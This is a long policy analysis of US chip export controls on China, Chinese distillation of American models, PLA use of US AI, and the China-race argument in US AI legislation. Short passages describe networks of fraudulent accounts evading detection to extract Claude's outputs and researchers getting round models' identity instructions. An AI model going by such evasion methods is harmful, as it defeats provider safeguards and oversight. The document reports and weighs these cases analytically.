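| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the strongest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and machines for making advanced chips | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the requirement to those versions | Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15 per cent of the H100's raw computing speed |
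| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again, for 15 per cent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Opened a route to licences for the H200, more than six times as fast as the H20 | Beijing made companies seek approval to buy |
| November 2026 | Required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Asian data centres sought American customers |

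The H20 was a better chip than its computing speed suggests. Training a model depends mostly on computing speed, but answering users' questions also depends on how fast a chip reads its memory, which the H20 did faster than the H100. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises American officials for taking months, despite warnings, to stop sales of chips suited to running models.

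Before November 2026 a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule covers data centres providing "significant" computing power to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so it also applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is a qualifying American-owned company. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, called the hardware "super intelligence" chips in its announcement, although ordinary chatbots run on them too.

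### Counting China's computing power

No one publishes a reliable total for China's AI chips, so analysts add up domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented overseas. They usually express the total as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Huawei's 910C has about 0.8 times the raw speed of an H100.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the difference probably comes from chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled foreign parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of the main components before Washington found out that they were for Huawei. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026,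 equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100s. Huawei may have missed that target, because each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has mostly had to import.

Legal chip imports are easier to estimate than smuggled ones, because analysts can use Nvidia's accounts and surveys of its suppliers. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s in 2024, equivalent to 150,000 H100s for training.

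Estimates of chip smuggling draw on court cases, resellers' offers and sales to countries that seem to buy more chips than they use. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all the smuggled chips were H100s, 140,000 of them would nearly match the combined raw speed of the H20s legally supplied to China that year, and 10,000 would equal about 7 per cent of it.

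Rented chips are the hardest to count because trade statistics record where the chips are located rather than where their users are. An analyst could easily miss the chips in a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba, or count them twice if someone later smuggled them into China.

The totals also depend on what analysts compare. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Rhodium Group compared countries instead, and forecast that the United States would have about seven times as much computing power as China in 2027. The two estimates could both be right if much of China's computing power comes from foreign chips. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden administration and supports the controls, but even if his figure were doubled, Huawei would still be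 far behind Nvidia.

### Evidence that the controls bind

Export controls cannot easily stop a single training run. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underlying R1, in under two months on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. RAND argues that controls affect an entire industry more than a single run, because they make everything more expensive. A company also needs chips for failed experiments and for serving its customers.

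Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July because demand had outrun its computing power. A sudden rush of customers can overwhelm an American company too, so the pause alone is weak evidence that export controls are holding Moonshot back. But according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, the company was also reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from sale to Chinese companies, for a much larger model called Kimi K4.

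The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

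Longer gaps between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If every major Moonshot model trailed the frontier by five months at release, the company's newest model would be eight months behind on average with releases every six months (five plus half of six), and 11 months behind with releases every 12 months. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both averages.

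Moonshot's expectation is a forecast, and it is unclear what the people making it stand to gain. Washington could also still grant licences. One of the sources blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on American companies' defences against copying. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes pressure from both the chip rule and these defences in the same month, so if Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the chip rule caused.

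A fall in chip rental prices may be an early sign that the rule had some effect. The Business Times cites an index in which the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Lost Chinese demand could explain this 7 per cent fall, but so could the opening of new data centres.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

In May 2025 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He had an obvious interest in the sales, but Chinese policy has moved toward self-reliance, which fits his account. According to MERICS, earlier official documents on AI still called for international cooperation, but in April 2025 Xi urged a national effort to build an "independent and controllable" system of hardware and software. Zhipu reportedly trains language models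 on Huawei chips. A Reuters review of tenders and patents, published in Taipei Times (2025), found that PLA affiliates were also seeking and using Huawei chips.

China's push for domestic chips began before the export controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but Beijing would have wanted those chips anyway.

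An Nvidia sale in China replaces a Huawei sale only if Huawei can make more chips than it can sell. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power. The low estimates of Huawei's production fit the second case better, at least for now, and the controls on chipmaking machines and memory help keep that production limited.

Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China is stronger in the long term. Developers have written AI software for its chips for more than a decade, and switching to Huawei's chips takes time and causes errors. Developers who have already switched are less likely to come back. But Beijing has held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200, so Washington cannot keep China dependent on Nvidia just by offering to sell.

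### What PLA documents add to the argument

McFaul and Bresnick of CSET argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) that American computing power helps the PLA in two ways. The PLA uses models that Chinese companies trained on American chips, and it tries to buy the chips themselves. They say they found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Congress considered several bills on chips after the paper appeared.

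One PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. In July 2025 another buyer wanted a server with H20s for a simulation. In July 2024 a buyer requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips. These documents are good evidence against Huang's claim that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot estimate how many such chips the PLA uses, and that many other requests require domestic technology.

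This is a small amount of computing power. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The laboratory's 16 chips could hold eight copies. Ten million core hours equals about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, which is the work of about 18 large server processors. No export control can reliably keep 16 chips out of a country that may have smuggled in more than 100,000 in a year, and Huawei's chips would also be adequate for much of this work.

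The same goes for most battlefield AI. A sonar classifier or a drone's image-recognition software has to run on a small onboard computer, and training it takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Simulating weapons, running thousands of AI agents against foreign networks, or searching every satellite image of the Pacific can take much more computing power. A national chip shortage might affect those uses, although the PLA could ask to be served before commercial customers.

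So the case for controls has to rest mainly on the other mechanism, in which fewer chips lead to weaker Chinese models for the PLA to use. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's frontier companies will "ultimately" hamper the PLA too. This is convincing for tasks such as hacking, where a better model finds security flaws that a weaker one misses. It is less convincing for one of their own examples, a system for translating, writing documents and comparing images, because a year-old model could do those tasks well enough. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model that chip controls would not have kept from the PLA.

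### How copying a model works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This can partly make up for a shortage of chips. American companies routinely distill their own models but object when competitors distill them, which breaches the companies' terms and often involves false accounts.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use one AI model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The teacher can write practice problems and solutions, show its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts at hard tasks. Grading is particularly useful for long software jobs, where only a capable model can judge whether the result works. In each case, the student's developer saves computing power because the teacher's owner runs the teacher.

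DeepSeek's paper on R1 illustrates how well training on another model's answers can work. The company took a model with 32 billion parameters and trained one copy by trial and error on hard problems and another on R1's answers. The first copy solved 47 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems and the second about 73 per cent. DeepSeek was training a small model on the answers of its own much larger one, so the gain for a model already near the frontier could be much smaller.

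### What the American companies allege

Anthropic made its accusations in February and June 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October study from SCSP, a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, collects the numbers and labels them allegations by the provider, not independently verified counts. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February accusations involved 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments), or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The table applies that rate to every company to estimate roughly how much text was involved.

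| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 270–720 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 120–325 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |

CNAS argues that even if the tokens were divided among the three companies Anthropic named in February, each company's share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train R1. That is roughly right for MiniMax, whose share would be 19 to 51 times as large. DeepSeek's share would be smaller than the R1 set. DeepSeek may have taken more through channels Anthropic can't see, but the published count is weak evidence that DeepSeek depends on Claude.

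Anthropic gave more specific evidence of concealment. It described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that the company shut down. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Much of this traffic passes through intermediaries known as transfer stations, which hide where requests come from. SCSP points out that transfer station customers are not necessarily distilling, since people in China also use these services to get round regional restrictions.

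The White House has accused Moonshot of both evading chip export controls and copying model outputs. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in a July post that Moonshot had used restricted GB300 chips in Thailand. He also said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable through "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched access methods to avoid detection. He published no evidence with the post. If he meant Fable 5, whose first scores date from June, Moonshot had only weeks to use it before announcing Kimi K3. That would have been enough time to use it in the later stages of training, but not to build the whole model.

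### How much of a model's ability came from copying?

The House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee made the strongest claim after investigating Chinese models. They found in November 2026 that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. "Much" implies that they measured this share, but CNAS, which also wants tougher action, considers such a measurement nearly impossible. The committees also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

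A proper test of how much copying helps would be to train a Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without the copied answers. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and CNAS says the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do better at science and coding than at abstract puzzles, but CNAS notes that this might be because science and coding answers are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

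A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got around several models' instructions about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then gave answers identifying it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek's V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model could learn such answers from the public web, which is full of text in which ChatGPT and Claude introduce themselves, without its developer sending a question to OpenAI. Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, nonetheless takes the answers as proof of distillation.

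America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady gap between American and Chinese models suggests a regular cycle of American releases and Chinese copies. The gap has not been very steady, ranging from four to 14 months on Epoch AI's figures. SCSP reads the same index as showing Chinese models about 26 points behind in September 2023, three in January 2025 and about nine that November. Alibaba's alleged campaign began in April 2026, so it can't explain the earlier narrowing. Chinese researchers could also stay a few months behind by reading American papers and rebuilding what they describe.

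Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, thinks distillation helps only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He cites Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise and the large number of Chinese researchers at leading conferences. His position seems the most defensible. The scale and secrecy of the alleged campaigns suggest that the companies found the outputs valuable, but nobody has shown that they needed them to build good models.

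### Kimi K3's weak cyber score

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have many examples of coding but few of exploits in its training data.

The hypothesis is plausible. If it is right, a copied model should be weak mainly in the subjects that the filters block. The early results for Kimi K3 don't fit this well, because the model was also weak in advanced mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. Moonshot may instead have used its limited computing power on coding agents. Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on Firefox, so a Chinese company can evidently acquire some of these skills, whatever it learned from American models.

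### Chinese military researchers and American models

The July 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation fellow, had analysed over 60 of them. Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen more cases.

The clearest case is from PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers wanted AI to summarise military source code, but could not put classified code into a foreign service. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise other code, then trained a smaller Chinese model on those summaries to do the job inside military networks. Its summaries were about as good as GPT-3.5's. Reuters describes the unit as working on military intelligence and cyber-warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force because its number begins with 96.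 At the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that classifies social media posts.

Reuters also reports that the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and that the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for recognising targets at sea. Both are distillation in the technical sense, but Reuters does not say that either team used an American model as the teacher. Counting every paper that mentions distillation would therefore exaggerate how much the PLA takes from American companies.

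Papers appear a year or two after the work, so most of these describe models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung regards them as the minimum of what China can now do. The need they describe may have passed, since several free Chinese models are now much better than GPT-3.5. Cheung calls distillation's role in Chinese AI important but "not decisive". Three of his footnotes, including the one for the North University study, seem to be attached to the wrong claims, so anyone checking his sources needs to match the titles to the claims first.

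### Chinese replies

Moonshot denied copying and credited Kimi K3 to its own innovations. The Chinese government accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American firms have done similar things. The comparison is partly fair, because American companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. But the comparison does not rebut the charge of using thousands of false accounts.

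A commentary from Fudan University describes the dispute as a way for Washington to extend its domestic policy abroad. It cites a Reuters report that the State Department had told its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue of Chinese companies taking American AI. The diplomatic campaign is real, but the accusations could still be true.

A legal scholar at Xiangtan University, whose article Cheung summarises, defends the practice more openly. The scholar argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does, so American companies can hardly enforce their bans on distillation. The scholar proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the owners object. This proposal is not evidence against Moonshot, but it would have little purpose if Chinese developers had nothing left to learn from American models.

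## The race argument in American AI legislation

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill. Since then President Trump and members of Congress have tried several other ways to override, or preempt, state AI laws.

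### The moratorium and its successors

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the states have written many of the rules. The moratorium would have suspended those rules without creating national ones. Arbel and Tokson collected some of the arguments for it. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist warned that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements told voters that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, urged Americans to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations" when he announced a hearing that May.

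The 99–1 vote understates support for the moratorium. Cruz had agreed on a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but when she abandoned it, he and other supporters voted to remove the clause. Still, the vote shows that senators had little fear of opposing a measure promoted as necessary to beat China.

By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at the signing (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*). The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance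 across many domains". It calls for a national standard and, until Congress passes one, for action against "the most onerous and excessive" state laws (quoted in Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. California had enacted SB 53, its main law on advanced models, less than three months earlier (Arroyo, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025).

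The proposals of 2026 offered something in return for overriding the states.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal safety rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Ten-year suspension | None | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and funding threats | A request for Congress to act | Signed |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Requirements for the most advanced models | Partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
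| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Narrower override | Published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports | In committee |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, power to block models | Talks stalled |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within two weeks, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) had asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its effect on state law, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. LegiScan's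 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that House leaders sent the new bill to committee on 23 July.

In the Senate, Cruz worked with the majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they could not agree on who would run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) report that Cruz told them any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and January, when the new Congress begins and bills that have not passed lapse.

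### From "China is close" to "do not regulate"

China's closeness in AI justifies setting aside state laws only if other conditions also hold. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, identifies three: deregulation has to produce a lasting lead, rules have to slow developers enough to matter, and the extra speed has to make the country safer than the rules would have.

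How much a rule slows developers depends on the kind of rule. Suppose a law held back every new American model for a month of testing. CAISI estimated that the latest Chinese models were six to eight months behind, so the gap between released models would shrink to five to seven months. It would not keep shrinking with each release, as long as companies could work on the next model during testing. A law that slowed research itself by 10 per cent would set American companies back further, by about 1.2 months of progress every year, or six months in five years. That would eliminate a six-month lead if Chinese companies kept their pace.

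SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so complying with it should cost less than complying with either of these hypothetical laws. The moratorium would have suspended rules regardless of their cost. Its supporters' better argument was that complying with 50 different laws could be expensive even if each one were mild. But that argument supports a single national law, which the moratorium didn't include.

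Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often help innovation. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found mostly small effects on competitiveness. This is better evidence that rules need not harm competitiveness much than that they help innovation. To show that leads disappear quickly, he cites a fall in the performance gap from nine to two per cent in 13 months, but by late 2026 the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index was growing again. This weakens his claim, though it also makes it harder to argue that the United States has no time for safety rules.

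China also regulates AI, which weakens the argument of the moratorium's supporters. Its registration and security-assessment rules began applying to public AI services in August 2023, so DeepSeek caught up with American companies under rules that were in some ways stricter than Biden's order on AI. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks complained that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

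China's example refutes the idea that a country must avoid regulation to stay competitive, though its rules may still have slowed Chinese companies down. The rules are also a poor template for American safety law. They mostly concern political content, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, even though a dangerous model can do harm before release.

### What the critics dispute

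Scholars objected to the race framing well before the moratorium. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding (2018), in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, reviewed a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google's business in China. Lee expected China to match or overtake the United States, partly because it had so much data. The reviewers replied that a dataset is mostly useful for questions about the same subject. Records of what Chinese consumers read may help a company recommend news but would not help a navy find submarines. The reviewers also warned against taking Chinese plans at face value. Analysts had cited a $150 billion chip fund as proof of Beijing's strength, but the fund had invested only $12 billion in four years.

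Justin Sherman, then a fellow at the think tank New America, similarly argued that "AI" is a catch-all term for very different technologies, according to HSToday's summary of his longer essay. The objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. One language model can now write business software, look for security flaws in a network and summarise intelligence reports, so a general lead in AI means more than it used to. But sonar classifiers and facial recognition still need their own data and engineering, and a country can lead in one and lag in another.

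Sherman's shorter essay, *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (Nextgov, 2019), describes how closely the two countries' AI industries were connected. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers from both countries wrote papers together. Sherman still wanted targeted sanctions for the theft of American technology and more FBI work on cybercrime. Some of the connections he described have weakened under export controls and political pressure, but newer ones have replaced them. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1.

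Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may cause its rivals to speed up too. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. However, a follower can speed up without narrowing the gap. Chinese companies could also study the American models of autumn 2026, but they still fell further behind. Arbel and Tokson also accept that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because these depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy.

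The critics also deny that one country's gain must be the other's loss. Sherman gives the example of software that predicts cancer, which could help patients in both countries. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a product does not become much more useful as more people use it, so customers can easily switch to a rival. Lee, by contrast, had expected the companies with the most users to collect the most data and pull ahead. So far the evidence favours Arbel and Tokson, since developers readily switch between models. But one country's military use of AI can harm the other. If AI helps the Chinese navy find American submarines, the United States is worse off, even if the same technology also saves patients.

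Whether the contest has a finish line depends on whether moving first brings the advantage that the AGI Manhattan Project's supporters expected. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks it also depends on the political situation. Getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. In his view, someone who calls AI a race should believe both that it will be a superweapon and that the United States and China are in a struggle for survival.

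### How fear of a race can start one

The table shows a simple version of the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like a threat to the other. Each government either tests new AI systems carefully or rushes them into use. The first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

| | China tests | China rushes |
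|---|---|---|
| United States tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both test. If China tests, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from testing and 3 from rushing, so it should test. If China rushes, the United States gets 0 from testing and 2 from rushing, so it should rush. The right choice for the United States therefore depends on what it expects China to do.

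Suppose Washington believes that China will test with probability *p*. Testing is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If American officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that China will test, they should test too (3.2 against 2.8). If alarming reports lower their estimate to 60 per cent, they should rush (2.6 against 2.4), even if nothing has changed in China. Beijing then sees the Americans rushing and does the same, and both end up with 2 instead of 4.

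The result changes if the first country to get powerful AI can dominate the other. Each country's payoff for rushing alone might then be 5 instead of 3, which would make rushing the better choice whatever the other side does. Correcting Washington's beliefs about China would no longer be enough, and the two governments would need an agreement that each could check. AI Impacts, a research group, makes the same distinction when it points out that people can race even when speed is not in their interest. A legislator who hears that "we are in a race" should ask which of these two situations the speaker means.

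Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the best-known account of the risk in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, a federal safety rule could ease the pressure by slowing all of them equally, whereas a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors.

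There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the White House plan, which opens with a line about "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, and American chip controls have probably mattered more than the rhetoric, because they gave Chinese companies a practical reason to stop relying on the United States.

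### How companies used the claim

An article in Transformer gives the fullest account of how the industry used the race argument. It is based on a forthcoming paper by the article's writer, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, who traced the argument through newspaper advertisements, company submissions, congressional hearings and campaign spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's lead.

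OpenAI's 2025 submission on the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, from new data centres to looser copyright rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the company's argument that copyright limits on training data would hurt the United States in a race to AGI. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

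These examples are good evidence that companies used the claim when it suited them, but they do not show that it changed a vote. The researchers looked for lobbying that mentioned China, so they cannot say what share of the industry's lobbying mentioned it, or whether that lobbying worked better than the rest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by the risk of their uses. A year later he signed SB 53. A stronger study would compare similar bills whose opponents did and did not bring up China, or show legislators different versions of the same argument and record their responses.

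Transformer also has an interest in the subject. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on AI risk and has close links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funded CSET and RAND, whose researchers helped shape the case for chip controls. The article discloses these ties and criticises those groups as well as the companies that oppose regulation.

The companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, disagreed over chip exports. A January commentary in Fortune (2026) accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of emphasising safety at home while stoking an arms-race story abroad. But wanting safety rules for American companies is consistent with wanting fewer chips for Chinese ones, and Amodei's position shows that someone can believe in the race and still want regulation.

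### The defenders' case

Defenders of the race framing point out that the rivalry is real, and most critics agree. China's national AI plan of 2017 called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed for world leadership by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about American authorship is therefore too strong for the rivalry as a whole, though it may be right about the narrower story of a race to superintelligence. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) dates the present contest to late 2022, when Washington imposed its first big chip controls and OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says DeepSeek's success in early 2025 ended easy assumptions about American leadership. He thinks control of AI is a proper concern for governments because it has both civilian and military uses.

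Some defenders go much further. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* (2026) calls the contest an arms race with "nothing less than freedom itself" at stake. The surveillance in Xinjiang is a good reason not to want the Chinese Communist Party to set the world's rules for AI, but a much weaker reason to stop California from requiring safety plans, because those plans do not help Chinese police.

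James Lewis, writing for CEPA, supports competing hard with China but rejects the arms-race label. He argues that Beijing believes it must surpass the United States and that neither government is willing to compromise. But he notes that nobody can measure who is ahead in AI by counting, as navies once counted battleships. He wants Washington to speed up research and strengthen its links with foreign innovators, and he thinks trying to hinder opponents can weaken American leadership.

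Defenders can also argue that urgency brings funding for safety as well as speed. The AI Action Plan calls for research into how to understand and control AI systems, even though its stated aim is to win the race. A government that fears losing its best models to Chinese spies has a reason to make laboratories more secure, and Congress may be more willing to fund such work as national security than as consumer protection. But safety depends on more than funding. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth openly used the race as a reason to accept less safety when he ordered the military to adopt AI faster. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a system does not do what people intend.

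### What policy might have been without the framing

The moratorium would probably have existed without China. Technology companies dislike following different laws in each state, and many Republicans prefer light regulation. In 1998 Congress stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access, when there was no Chinese competitor to worry about. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", an argument that does not depend on whether China is ahead or behind.

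Biden's officials also believed that the United States was in an AI race with China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior staff had come back to China. Yet Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety information to the government, and Trump's officials cancelled it. Because both administrations believed in the race, that belief cannot explain why their policies differed. Their views on regulation and the companies and donors around them probably explain more of the difference.

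Events in 2026 also count against the idea that talk of a race prevents regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how, within a few weeks, a safety bill for advanced models passed in Illinois and the White House issued an order on AI security. The order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) discusses the result as a licensing system in practice. The administration had promised to remove barriers to AI, but it was now delaying the leading American models with the same kind of law it uses to keep chips from China.

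These checks do not prove that the framing is harmless. Officials may have acted because the new models frightened them, and they might have acted sooner, or through a proper law, if they had worried less about China, but nobody can test this. Sacks told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the failure of the moratorium is a large exception. The race argument seems to be more effective at justifying what politicians already want than at changing their minds.

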